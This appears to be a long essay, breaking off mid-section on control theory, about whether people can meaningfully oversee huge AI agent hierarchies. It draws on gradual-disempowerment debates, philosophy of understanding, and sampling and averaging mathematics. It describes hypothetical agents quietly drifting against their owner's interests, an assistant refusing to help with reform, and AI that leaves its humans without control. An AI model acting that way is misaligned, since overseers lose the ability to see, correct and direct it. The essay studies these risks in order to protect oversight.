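# What meaningful human understanding of a very large system requires

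## What it could mean to understand a system too large to read

A large firm makes more decisions in a day than its director could read in a year, and a national economy makes more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet people speak of understanding firms and economies, and they hold chief executives and finance ministers responsible for what happens in them. The question of what it means to understand a system too large to read now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and take actions, such as placing an order or writing to a customer, without asking a person before each one. Agents can give work to other agents, which can pass work on in turn, forming an agent hierarchy with a person or small group at the top. A firm, economy or set of AI agents is a very large system when it makes far more decisions than one person could read. Its overseer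 is the person whose job is to notice when it goes wrong and correct it.

How much an overseer must understand depends on what "understand" means. The word covers at least four things: familiarity with particular decisions, the ability to predict what the system will do, the ability to intervene in it, and a grasp of its aggregate patterns. People often have one of these without the others.

### A retailer with 111,110 agents

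Suppose the owner of a retail chain directs ten AI agents, one for fresh food, another for warehouses, another for refunds, and so on. Each of the ten directs ten more, and the pattern continues for five levels. The levels hold 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, 111,110 in all, with nine in ten at the bottom. If every agent makes 100 decisions a day, such as how many crates of lettuce to order or whether to refund a broken kettle, together they make 11,111,000 decisions a day, or about 129 every second.

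The owner reads 200 of these decisions a day, which takes her six hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. She sees about one decision in 55,000. She would need 152 years to read everything her agents decided on a single Monday. To have it all read by Tuesday night, she would need more than 55,000 human readers, or one for every two agents, which would largely defeat the purpose of having agents. Reading more would not help much. If she doubled her reading, she would see one decision in about 28,000, and if the chain added a sixth level of agents while she read at her old pace, she would see one in about 555,000.

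She could read summaries instead. Ten agents report to her, and each is responsible for 11,111 agents, including itself, which together make 1,111,100 decisions a day. If each of the ten sends her a 500-word page every evening, each word has to cover about 2,200 decisions. The page omits almost everything, and she cannot tell from reading it what was omitted.

### Gradual disempowerment and the optimistic case

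A whole society in this position may have a worse problem than a single retailer does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of GDP. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and its soldiers can refuse an order. Once AI does the work, people lose their unintentional influence and much of their deliberate influence too. A loss in one area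 then spreads to others, as when firms that no longer need workers spend their profits on changing the law. This account is still debated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person it serves wants. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning individual systems is a sufficient remedy. They use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which any system, from a program to a whole economy, satisfies what humans want, and they hold that an economy can drift away from human interests while each AI system in it follows its own local goals. At the retailer, the pricing agents raise prices in towns with no other shop because the agents above them asked for better margins, and the purchasing agents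 drop small farms whose invoices arrive late. No agent disobeys anybody, but after five years the owner has a firm that she would never have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues are also doubtful about closer monitoring, because AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and because human review of AI decisions in government may itself depend on more AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the online discussion that followed. He argued that if "single-single" alignment is solved, meaning that one AI system can serve one person faithfully, and the systems are also wise, people will ask them what different ways of organising a government or a company would lead to. People will then reject any structure that would leave humans with no power. He was very sceptical that people would have such assistants and never get around to asking them.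 His argument relied on self-interest rather than public spirit. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they will want the AI that runs their organisation to be honest with them, and they can vote for a change when they learn that things are going badly. He allowed a possible exception for problems that many parties can solve only together.

Tom Davidson made a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes that Collins (2026) lists among the core readings on the subject in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Davidson pointed out that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If the technical problem of alignment is solved, these people can have truthful, superhuman assistants to warn them that their present course ends in catastrophe, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He thought all humans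 could still be disempowered despite aligned AI, but guessed that this was ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, has accepted part of the argument. He agrees, crediting Greenblatt, that agents serving one person or organisation will eventually start to work on the problem of disempowerment on that party's behalf.

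These replies make up the optimistic case that people with intent-aligned AI can learn from it what they need to know about a very large system, and so stay in charge.

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that leaders already direct their institutions less than they seem to. On his account, a prime minister or chief executive largely serves the logic of the institution, avoids harming its supposed beneficiaries too flagrantly, and gets status and money in return. If he is right, it is less reassuring that leaders have long governed firms and economies they did not understand in detail. To Davidson he offered the example of the British tax office, which descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. The king once had considerable control over this revenue and could spend it. The office still bears his name, but he now has almost no say. Kulveit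 expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, too, rather than its nominal head. He also asked who the "we" doing the asking would be. He imagined a polite assistant that confirms its user is heading toward disempowerment and that the cure is a massive reform of government, then apologizes that it isn't allowed to help with that and offers mental health advice instead.

Royal history does not settle the matter. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Duvenaud added the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Another participant in the online discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way because they had taken note. Both accounts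 describe people who knew quite well what was happening to them but had no way to do anything about it.

Another objection is that human understanding takes too long. One contributor argued that when AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its humans to reach an informed decision is committing suicide. In the retailer's case, the agents make 463,000 decisions in the hour their owner spends thinking. The same contributor imagined two teams of humans and AI, A and B, that compete for a week, after which only the stronger survives. Team A's people tell their AI to gain all the power it can for the team. Team B's people give the same order, on condition that they stay in charge. The contributor predicted that A would win, but that its people would have lost control of the team by then. Greenblatt questioned the assumption that only one team can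 survive, and doubted that B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. He argued that B's AI can compete exactly as hard as A's, as long as it leaves the long-run use of the winnings to its humans and uses a tiny share of them to keep those humans alive. This is a good reply if the humans need a say only over the ends, but a weaker one if they have to follow what the AI is doing along the way.

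That difference is easier to see once the optimistic case is in pieces. It has four premises:

1. The people in charge ask their AI how the system works and where it is heading.
2. The answers are true, and relevant to what those people need to know.
3. From the answers, the people come to understand enough.
4. They can act on what they have understood.

Most of the exchange concerns the first and fourth premises. Kulveit doubts that the right people will ask and that they could do much with the answer, and the argument from competition is that they won't have time to ask or to act on the answer. When Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the opposing view, he described a public that comes to prefer assistants that play down the danger. Alignment research addresses the second premise, and some writers grant much of it. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* assumes that AI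 systems shut down when asked and have at least a minimal intent alignment, so humans may well have superhuman advisers who are not plotting against them. It still finds several ways humans could lose power permanently.

The third premise gets much less attention, and it is more questionable than it looks. Suppose the owner asks her assistant whether anything is going wrong, and the assistant replies that the purchasing agents have come to favour suppliers with tidy invoices, so that within two years the chain will depend on three large farms. She has learned one true and important thing about her firm, but she doesn't know which instruction would reverse the trend or what else that instruction would disrupt. She can ask about this too, and the assistant can draw up forty changes for her to approve. If she approves them all because she trusts the assistant, it is unclear whether she has understood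 anything or only agreed.

A defender of the optimistic case may answer that it makes no difference. Greenblatt held that a capable AI that truly serves a person does better to make all the decisions on that person's behalf than just to give advice, and that what matters is who finally gets to spend the profits. Davidson thought that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent humans are. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a related point about statistics of AI use: even if AI wrote everybody's code, people might not have lost power in any important sense. These points are fair, and they show that the owner isn't in trouble merely because she reads one decision in 55,000. But without the third premise, the optimistic case depends entirely on the second. An owner who understands nothing about her firm cannot tell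 a true answer from a pleasing one, so her approval only delays the assistant's decisions. Good evidence that an AI system deserves such trust is also likely to take a lot of time and resources to gather, as the contributor with the two teams remarked, and competitors who do without it will move faster. The owner therefore needs to understand something about her firm, and the remaining question is what.

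### Four senses of understanding, and a test for each

Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge, but an outsider could still test how well the system's owner understands it. Ideally, the outsider would test her twice, once alone and once with her assistant, because comparing the results shows how much of the understanding is her own.

Acquaintance with particular decisions means knowing what the system decided in individual cases, and on what grounds. To test this, the outsider draws twenty decisions from yesterday's log, asks the owner what the agent chose and why, and checks her answers against the record. If the draw is random, she will nearly always score zero. At her rate of reading, with a test every day, she can expect to recognise one decision about every seven and a half years. A diligent owner might do well if the outsider instead drew the twenty decisions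 with the most money at stake. But then something has to rank eleven million decisions by importance before she reads any of them, and an illegal refusal to refund a kettle would not rank high. A clerk who reads refund claims all day can describe the kettle, the customer's two angry letters and the agent's reason for refusing, but can only guess whether refunds are rising across the chain, what they will cost next month, or how to reduce them.

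A board member may be the clerk's exact opposite, with a grasp of aggregate patterns, which means knowing the totals, averages, trends and regularities of the whole without knowing the cases behind them. We could test this by asking the board member, without notes, what share of purchases goes to the ten largest suppliers, whether delivery times have grown over the past year, and whether refunds go up after a price cut, then checking the answers against the firm's ledger. Somebody who studies the quarterly figures could answer all of these and still miss a good deal. Suppose customers make 200,000 refund claims a day and the agents grant 188,000 of them, or 94%. One agent handles 100 claims a day, all from a district it has come to associate with fraud, and begins to refuse every one. The number of refunds falls by about 94 and the rate falls to 93.95%, which still rounds to 94%. The board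 member's figure remains correct but doesn't reveal that the agent is refusing the district's claims. The board member also doesn't know whether price cuts cause refunds or the agents just tend to cut the prices of shoddy goods.

The ability to predict is the ability to say in advance, better than a simple baseline, what the system will do if nobody changes it. The baseline matters, because anybody can foretell that a shop will be busy in December. Every Friday the owner seals a forecast of next week's sales, empty shelves and refunds, and the outsider compares her errors with those of a mechanical rule, for instance that each figure will equal that of the same week last year. After a year of Fridays her skill is

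skill = 1 − (her average error ÷ the rule's average error).

If the rule misses sales by 4% on average and she misses by 3%, her skill is 0.25. A skill of zero means she predicts no better than the rule, and a negative skill means she predicts worse. The board member may well score zero, since last year's figures already contain most of what the board member knows. An analyst outside the firm who has never seen any of its decisions might score far higher. Suppose the analyst has noticed that sales rise two weeks after the warehouse agents order extra cardboard boxes, and uses this to beat the rule every year. If the owner ordered extra boxes to raise sales, sales would not rise and the analyst's prediction would be wrong, because the agents order boxes when they already expect sales.

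The analyst lacks the ability to intervene, which means changing the system so that an intended result follows without serious unintended ones. To test whether the owner has this ability, the outsider names a result, say a fifth less spoiled food within three months, and privately lists things that must not get worse, such as empty shelves, late payments to farmers and complaints. The outsider then picks half of the stores at random, and the owner gives new instructions for those while the rest carry on as before. She passes if spoilage in her half ends up a fifth lower than in the other half and nothing on the list has got seriously worse. The test is imperfect because the stores share warehouses, so a change in one half affects the other, and because some kinds of damage take longer than three months to show.

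She might pass it while failing the other three. Perhaps she has learned that whenever spoilage gets bad, telling the fresh-food agent to order five per cent less fixes it. She has no idea what the 11,110 agents below that one then do. She could not forecast next week's spoilage, and the only total she knows is the one in front of her. She would also do badly on what-if questions, which ask how the system would behave if part of it were different, for example if the chain closed its northern warehouse or paid its farmers in advance. A former owner who built the firm and sold it last year might answer such questions very well but have no power to change anything.

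An assistant can tell the owner a total, a forecast or the reason for a particular refusal in one sentence, and she then knows it. It can also give her an instruction that gets the result she wants today. But if suppliers, prices or the agents themselves change, the instruction may stop working, and she will have to ask again unless she has learned why it worked.

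## Philosophical accounts of understanding

Someone who knows why an instruction works can do more than someone who knows only that it works. Many philosophers reserve the word "understanding" for knowing why, though they neglected the subject for most of the twentieth century. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, dealt mainly with knowledge of single truths, and philosophers of science distrusted understanding because they took it for a feeling. Carl Hempel, who developed a standard account of scientific explanation, pointed out that people can be fully satisfied by a worthless explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), work on the subject surged after Henk de Regt distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding, either of which can occur without the other.

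### Connections and degrees

A person can know that it is raining without knowing why it rains or when it will stop, but understanding involves grasping how things are connected. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, considers three things we might mean by saying that Mary "knows" the New York subway. She might be acquainted with it because she rides it. She might know many truths about its history and routes, which she could have learned in a library without ever seeing a train. Or she might know how it works, meaning how its parts depend on one another. A person can know a great deal about the subway without knowing this. Grimm suggests that we credit Mary with this third kind of knowledge when we say that she understands the subway.

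Understanding also comes in degrees. Baumberger (2011) observes in *Types of understanding* that it hardly makes sense to say that one person knows better than another that it is raining, but one person can understand better than another why the climate has warmed. According to *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), a person who is committed to a theory of a subject understands the subject to the degree that she can use the theory, the theory fits the facts, and she has good grounds for holding it. How much of this she needs before we say simply that she "understands" depends on the context. A shareholder and the owner of a retail chain might say the same true things about refunds, and we could say that the shareholder understands them but the owner doesn't, because the owner has to do something about them.

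Baumberger distinguishes understanding why something happened from understanding a whole subject. The owner needs an explanation to understand why the chain dropped one lettuce farm, but she needs a theory or some other large body of information to understand how the chain buys food. Baumberger holds that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other, though some philosophers disagree. Whichever view is right, nobody could come to understand a very large system as a whole by collecting explanations one at a time.

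He also distinguishes understanding a theory from using it to understand the world. A historian can understand the phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of fire, but cannot use it to understand fire, because the theory is false. Similarly, the owner may follow every word of her assistant's report and understand nothing about her firm if the report is wrong.

### The ability view and its critics

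Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines getting into his 1991 Volkswagen and finding all its gauges dead. His mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, but no idea how it could. Being told more facts of this kind may not help, since a student can accept every line of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem holds.

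Grimm uses an idea from James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, to explain what understanding adds to knowing a cause. On this view, someone who understands why a thing happened can answer what-if questions about it. Suppose a woman in a café jolts her table with her knee and spills her coffee. A bystander who understands the spill can say what would have happened if she had hit the table harder or missed it. Someone who heard about the spill from a friend also knows the cause, but may be unable to say.

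A system has many such links. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm compares what the mind must take in to a dependence map, in which arrows join quantities and a change in one spreads along the arrows to others. A map of the retailer's purchasing might begin with a target for closing the monthly accounts quickly. The target affects how many late invoices the agents tolerate from a farm, which affects how many farms supply the chain. The number of farms then affects both the price of lettuce and the number of empty shelves after a frost. The owner grasps the map if she can imagine changing one of these quantities and follow the consequences. For example, relaxing the target would keep more farms, but filling the empty shelves from an emergency warehouse would not change the number of farms, because no arrow runs from empty shelves to farms.

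Such a map can be far shorter than a list. Suppose twenty factors affect spoilage, and each can be high or low. They can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, too many for anyone to learn every result. But if each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, every result can be calculated from twenty-one numbers, a starting level and one effect per factor. In real firms, the effect of one factor often depends on others, so the map has to be longer.

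A person might believe, on somebody's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet barely grasp how the two claims are connected. The moral philosopher Alison Hills says such a person lacks "cognitive control" of the connection, which would allow her to draw inferences from it. Baumberger adapts Hills's proposal into a list of abilities. A person who understands why a cause had its effect can follow and give an explanation of how the effect depends on the cause, infer the effect from the cause, and reason in the same way about similar cases, including imaginary ones. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, ties understanding more closely to action by requiring that a person be able to use the explanation to form rational intentions across a range of conditions.

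In *EMU Defended*, Kareem Khalifa argues that theories about how we know explanations already capture everything of philosophical interest in scientific understanding. On his view, to understand why something happened is to know a correct explanation of it. He grants that this involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another.

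Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, reaches the related conclusion that the abilities that come with understanding are not practical skills like a potter's ability to make a vase. In her example, a fire marshal tells a homeowner that a box of old nine-volt batteries sparked and burned his house down. The man remembers the jolt he got as a child from putting his tongue on such a battery, and he sees how tape over the top would have prevented the fire. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire, so she knows the cause but cannot answer any further question about it. Sullivan agrees that the father has abilities his daughter lacks, but she argues that even simple knowledge requires an ability. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to get the colour right when it changes.

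Paulina Sliwa gives a simpler explanation: the father just knows more truths about the fire. Hills and Baumberger reply that a person could know all these extra truths and still be unable to apply them to a new case. The objection is fair, but the two views have similar implications for a very large system. The owner cannot memorize a million separate answers, so she needs to know general truths and draw conclusions from them, whether or not that counts as a special ability. Both sides could also test her with the same unfamiliar what-if questions. They disagree about how she could become able to answer them. If understanding is only more knowledge, an honest assistant should be able to give it to her sentence by sentence.

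### Which of the four senses count

The clerk who reads the chain's refund claims all day knows why an agent refused to refund one kettle. Khalifa would presumably count this as understanding the refusal, and so would Woodward if the clerk could say what would have changed the agent's decision. But neither would say that the clerk understands the chain's refunds as a whole. Knowing the reasons for a thousand decisions may not reveal how one part of the chain depends on another.

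The analyst who forecasts sales from orders for cardboard boxes can predict them but fails Woodward's test, because ordering more boxes would not raise sales. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a standard for both machines and people that the analyst might meet. A person or program understands some property of a system if its internal model captures real regularities, stays stably connected to the system, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The link between box orders and sales seems to qualify, at least while the agents keep their habits. Freeborn calls his account thin and does not claim that it is enough for scientific understanding that explains causes. Acquaintance counts for little even on this account, since Freeborn gives no credit for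 memorised data.

A board member who grasps aggregate patterns could also meet Freeborn's standard if the patterns help with forecasting. *Explicating objectual understanding* allows for theories that classify things without explaining them, so a board member who could sort the stores into useful types might understand the chain a little. On Woodward's account, the board member would still need to know whether price cuts cause refunds.

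Smith's account comes closest to the ability to intervene, but it requires more than a method that works today. The owner who stops spoilage by ordering five per cent less knows one cause and its effect, but not how the rest of the firm works. Grimm would have to say that the former owner, who knows how the firm works but no longer has authority over it, understands it better than the present owner does. Understanding in his sense therefore covers the knowledge needed to intervene but not the authority.

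An older tradition most favors acquaintance with particular decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it from Giambattista Vico in the eighteenth century to the historian and philosopher R. G. Collingwood in the twentieth. Its members hold that to understand people we must reconstruct how the world looks to them. Collingwood wanted historians to find the thought that events express, and a clerk who spends months reading the reasons that agents give for their decisions is doing something similar. Critical theorists object that people are often unaware of the important causes of what they do. The retailer's purchasing agents are a good example. They have a sensible reason for dropping each farm, but none of those reasons includes the fact that the chain will soon depend on three large suppliers.

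### Models that are false but useful

Any model of the chain small enough for the owner to keep in her head will be false in places. Catherine Elgin argues that false models can still give understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports two of her examples. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But she understands evolution better than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. Copernicus's central claim that the Earth moves in a circle around the sun was also false, but astronomers understood the planets better with his theory than with the one it replaced.

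Duncan Pritchard replies that people who use simplified models need not believe anything false. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model that treats molecules as points, and competent physicists know that this is false. Someone who took the model literally would understand gases less well. Elgin grants that using a model does not require believing it. Michael Strevens argues that such models work because they leave out only what makes no difference to the thing we want to explain.

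Strevens's idea can be used to test a coarse model of a firm. Suppose the chain's 400 stores together order 44,000 lettuces a day, sell 40,000 and throw away 4,000. The owner pictures them as one enormous shop with the same totals. This simplification is harmless for some purposes. If the wholesale price rises by 10%, her lettuce bill also rises by 10%, whichever stores do the ordering. If nothing changes, she can expect to throw away about 4,000 lettuces tomorrow.

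She then tells every store to order five per cent less. In her picture, the enormous shop orders 41,800 lettuces, still sells 40,000 and throws away 1,800. In fact, half the stores had been ordering 120 each and selling 100, while the other half ordered 100 and sold them all. After the cut, the first 200 stores order 114 each and throw away 14, or 2,800 in total. The other 200 order 95 each and run out, so 1,000 customers a day go without. She wastes over 50 per cent more than she expected and has a shortage she did not expect. Ignoring the differences between stores had not affected her bill or her forecast, but it made her badly wrong about what the cut would do.

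She might also assume that each agent does what the agent above it asks. If she only wants to know how many lorries to buy next year, this is probably as harmless as treating molecules as points. For an overseer the assumption is dangerous, because her job is to notice when it stops being true. Pritchard's reply to Elgin suggests that she can safely use a false model as long as she knows where it is false. If her assistant built the model, she may not know what it left out. She can't learn this from accurate forecasts, since the enormous shop correctly forecast waste until she changed something.

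### Whether telling is enough

In the optimistic case, the owner comes to understand her firm because her assistant tells her about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews a long dispute over whether anyone can come to understand something this way. Myles Burnyeat wrote in 1980 that "understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is". A stranger can let someone know that the next train arrives at 4:15 just by saying so, but a teacher who explains how diabetes works cannot count on her students understanding it, however well she understands it herself. Linda Zagzebski's explanation is that each person has to see the connections first-hand. Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and that abilities rarely pass from one person to another in words.

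Others think the difficulty is exaggerated. Grimm argues that a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic" has passed on her understanding of why she is late as directly as the stranger passed on the time of the train. Kenneth Boyd holds that this works whenever the listener already has the right concepts. He also points out that knowledge passes easily enough from speaker to listener, even though nobody can believe something on another person's behalf. Other philosophers object that knowing a cause is already a little understanding, since even the driver with the dead gauges learned that they would have worked with a good switch. Grimm sympathises with this objection.

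Suppose the owner asks why her agents dropped a farm that had supplied lettuce for thirty years, and her assistant truthfully answers that its invoices kept arriving late. She can repeat this to the farmer, and she can answer one what-if question, since the explanation implies that punctual invoices would have saved the contract. But if the farmer asks why late invoices were enough to end a thirty-year arrangement, she can't explain it. If another farm starts to send its invoices late, she can't tell whether the agents will drop it too, because she doesn't know how late an invoice has to be or whether a low price makes up for it. She has even less idea what will happen to a farm that sends paper invoices on time.

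She might still act on what her assistant told her and order the agents to ignore late invoices. But the agents may be dropping farms with late invoices to meet the target for closing the monthly accounts. If so, they may drop the same farms for another reason, such as the number of separate payments small suppliers require. Her instruction would then fail even though everything her assistant told her was true.

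An owner who once worked in the chain's accounts office would get much more from the same sentence. She knows that a late invoice holds up the accounts, so she suspects that somebody has set a target and asks about it. She can then work out that farms with paper invoices are also in danger, and that a looser target for small suppliers would help more than an order to ignore lateness. Boyd and Grimm are right about her, since she needed only a sentence and a follow-up question, but Burnyeat and Hills are right about the owner without this experience, who could do little with that sentence.

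This is a problem for the optimistic case, because people need both honest answers and the concepts to use them. The former accountant learned her concepts by doing accounts, and fewer people will learn that way once agents do all the accounts. Some of the agents' reasons may also have no familiar counterpart. "Traffic" explains a late arrival because everyone has been stuck in it. If the agents choose farms by a score that combines thousands of measurements, there may be no such word for why a farm lost its contract.

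An assistant can also teach the owner by explaining the target, asking her what-if questions and correcting her answers until she gets new questions right. Burnyeat's and Hills's accounts allow this, since teachers help students understand things in the same way. But the owner has limited time for lessons, so she has to choose which parts of the firm to learn.

The owner might prefer to keep asking questions as they come up. Pritchard would expect somebody who learns that the moon causes the tides to keep asking until she sees how. But the owner has to suspect that there is something to ask. An owner who has never heard of the target has no reason to ask who set it. She may also be content with the answer about invoices, since people commonly overestimate how well they can explain things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

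Moral questions raise a further doubt. Many philosophers find it odd to conclude that eating meat is wrong merely because an expert said so. One explanation is that we want to understand moral matters, not just know the answers. Whether the chain should abandon a farm after thirty years is partly a moral question. If an owner lets her assistant settle it, she may get the right answer but be unable to defend the decision as her own.

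Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Suppose most assistants on the market flatter their users, and the owner happened to buy an honest one. Pritchard and Hills hold that she can understand what a good source explains, even though this kind of luck prevents her from knowing it. Grimm doubts that luck affects understanding and knowledge differently. He imagines a reader who believes twenty books full of lies and then picks up an accurate history of the Comanches, and he is as reluctant to say that this reader understands the Comanches as to say that the reader knows about them. Even if Pritchard and Hills are right, their view gives the owner little assurance, since she still can't tell which kind of assistant she bought.

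### What a group can understand

Perhaps no single person needs to understand the firm. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have checked all the evidence for its result. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no member does.

Connections are harder to divide among people than evidence is. Suppose the chain's buyer knows that farmers fall behind on paperwork after an early frost, and its accountant knows that farms lose their contracts when paperwork is late. Neither alone can foresee that an October frost will leave the chain short of suppliers in spring, but they can work it out if they talk. On the ability view, a group that reliably answers new what-if questions can plausibly be said to understand its subject, even if no member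 could answer them alone. Anyone who agrees with Zagzebski that people must see connections first-hand will be more inclined to say that nobody understood until the buyer and the accountant had talked.

Someone who wants people to stay in charge could be satisfied with a group of this kind, because its members are people who can object to what they find. It is less clear that a group of one owner and 111,110 agents would satisfy them. By Freeborn's criteria, which machines can meet, this group might understand the firm very well, but so might the agents without her. An outsider could test this by asking the whole group a set of what-if questions and then asking the agents alone the same questions. If the agents do just as well alone, the owner adds nothing to the group's understanding, which would not be enough for anyone who asks for "meaningful human control" over machines.

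The owner could instead hire fifty people, each of whom learns one part of the chain and meets the others every week. Each would be responsible for about 2,222 agents, and the fifty would still have to notice connections between their parts.

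## Mathematical results on sampling, averages and control

Fifty people would catch more than one person does, and we can calculate how much more. Suppose that a fraction p of all decisions contain a certain fault, and that an overseer reads n decisions at random and recognises the fault whenever she meets it. Each decision she reads is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. She therefore meets the fault at least once with probability

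1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one decision in 10,000 is faulty and she reads 200 a day, her chance of finding the fault on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she must read 29,956 decisions, the smallest n for which 0.9999^n is at most 0.05. This is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate. Reading that many would take her 150 days, during which the agents in a system as busy as the retailer's would repeat the fault more than 160,000 times. Fifty people reading at the same rate would cover 10,000 decisions a day, which would give them a 63% chance of finding the fault on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third.

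The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. A random sample of 30,000 works as well for a billion decisions as for a million, so sampling can keep pace with a growing system if the overseer cares only about the rate of faults, but not if she cares about their number. If all 30,000 sampled decisions are sound, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is faulty, but in a system that makes eleven million decisions a day, that could still mean almost 1,100 faults a day. The formula also assumes that the sample is random and that she never overlooks a fault. If she overlooks half of them, she has to read twice as many decisions. An agent hierarchy can meet the assumption of randomness better than a human firm can, provided that its agents log every decision.

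Faults that cluster in one place are harder to find. The agent that refuses every refund claim from one district makes about 94 wrong decisions a day, or one in every 118,000 the chain makes. Reading 200 random decisions gives a 0.17% chance of finding one. Reading 200 random refund claims raises the chance to 9%, but someone first has to suspect a problem with refunds.

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a way of searching that is much faster than reading cases one by one. Ashby's example is finding a single atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to hold about 10^73. Testing a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries too long to write across the page. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains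 the right one would take just over four minutes. In the same way, 24 questions would isolate one bad decision among eleven million. But each answer has to be correct, and a total can reveal which half contains the fault only if the fault changes it noticeably, which the district's refusals did not. An honest assistant might do better, which counts in favour of the optimistic case, although the overseer still has to tell it what to look for.

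A reader who checks a random sample of decisions may miss some harms, because they arise only from decisions in combination. Suppose one warehouse names a second as its emergency supplier, and the second names the first. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they leave both warehouses without a reserve if a flood closes the road between them and their other suppliers. The chance that a random sample of 200 decisions from eleven million includes both is about one in 3.1 billion. With one sample a day, that would happen on average once in 8.5 million years, and the reader would then have to pick out the right pair from 19,900 possible pairs.

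A slow drift is even harder to detect by checking single decisions. When purchasing agents drop one small farm after another, each decision may pass whatever standard the reader applies to single decisions. The fault rate p is then zero, and so is her chance of finding a fault, 1 − (1 − p)^n, even if she reads every decision. Ashby pointed out that we have to define a good series of outcomes separately, because the definition doesn't follow from what makes each outcome good. For example, one success in three is a good result for someone buying lottery tickets but a bad one for someone standing trial for murder three times.

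### Averages

An overseer may see a drift in the totals, but totals can also mislead her. Suppose agents handle 10,000 cases a month and somebody changes their instructions.

| | Cases before | Errors before | Cases after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Easy cases | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 9,000 | 180 (2%) |
| All cases | 10,000 | 550 (5.5%) | 10,000 | 300 (3.0%) |

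The error rate rose for hard cases and doubled for easy ones, yet the overall rate fell by almost half. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It arises because the overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of hard cases × their error rate) + (share of easy cases × their error rate).

Hard cases fell from 50% of the work to 10%. At the old error rates, that shift alone would have lowered the overall rate by 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 percentage points. The higher error rates added back 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points, for a net fall of 2.5 points. If the mix had stayed even, the new error rates would have produced an overall rate of 7%.

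Whether to trust the total or the separate error rates for easy and hard cases depends on why the mix of cases changed. If customers with hard cases have given up and gone elsewhere, the separate rates are the ones to trust, since the agents have become worse at both kinds of case and the total has improved only because their work is easier. But the same table is also consistent with a real improvement. Perhaps the agents now ask for missing documents before they decide, and this has turned 4,000 hard cases into easy ones. The 1,000 that stayed hard were always the worst, with an error rate of 12% before the change as well. The original 5,000 easy cases still produce 50 errors, and the 4,000 converted cases now produce 130 errors instead of 380. No case has a higher chance of error than before, so the total is the figure to trust.

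The table alone can't show which of the two explanations is right. The overseer has to know what caused cases to move from one group to the other, and the table shows only aggregate patterns. The paradox can arise whenever groups have different error rates and the mix of cases changes. Both conditions easily occur in an agent hierarchy, since agents pass work to one another and may themselves decide which cases to label as hard. Splitting the cases more finely doesn't help either, because the groups become too small to give reliable error rates. Ten yes-or-no features divide 10,000 cases into 1,024 groups of about ten each, and a group of ten with an error rate of 2% will show no errors four times out of five. An honest assistant could give her a thousand accurate comparisons, half of them encouraging, and she would still have to know which ones mattered.

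### Controllability and observability

Engineers who design autopilots and chemical plants have a precise theory of what an operator can see and steer, which owes much to the engineer Rudolf Kalman. In its simplest form, the system develops in steps according to two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x lists the n quantities that describe the system, u is the operator's instruction, and y is the report she receives. The matrix A contains the rates at which the quantities grow, shrink and affect one another, B contains the effect of an instruction on each quantity, and C determines how much each quantity contributes to the report.

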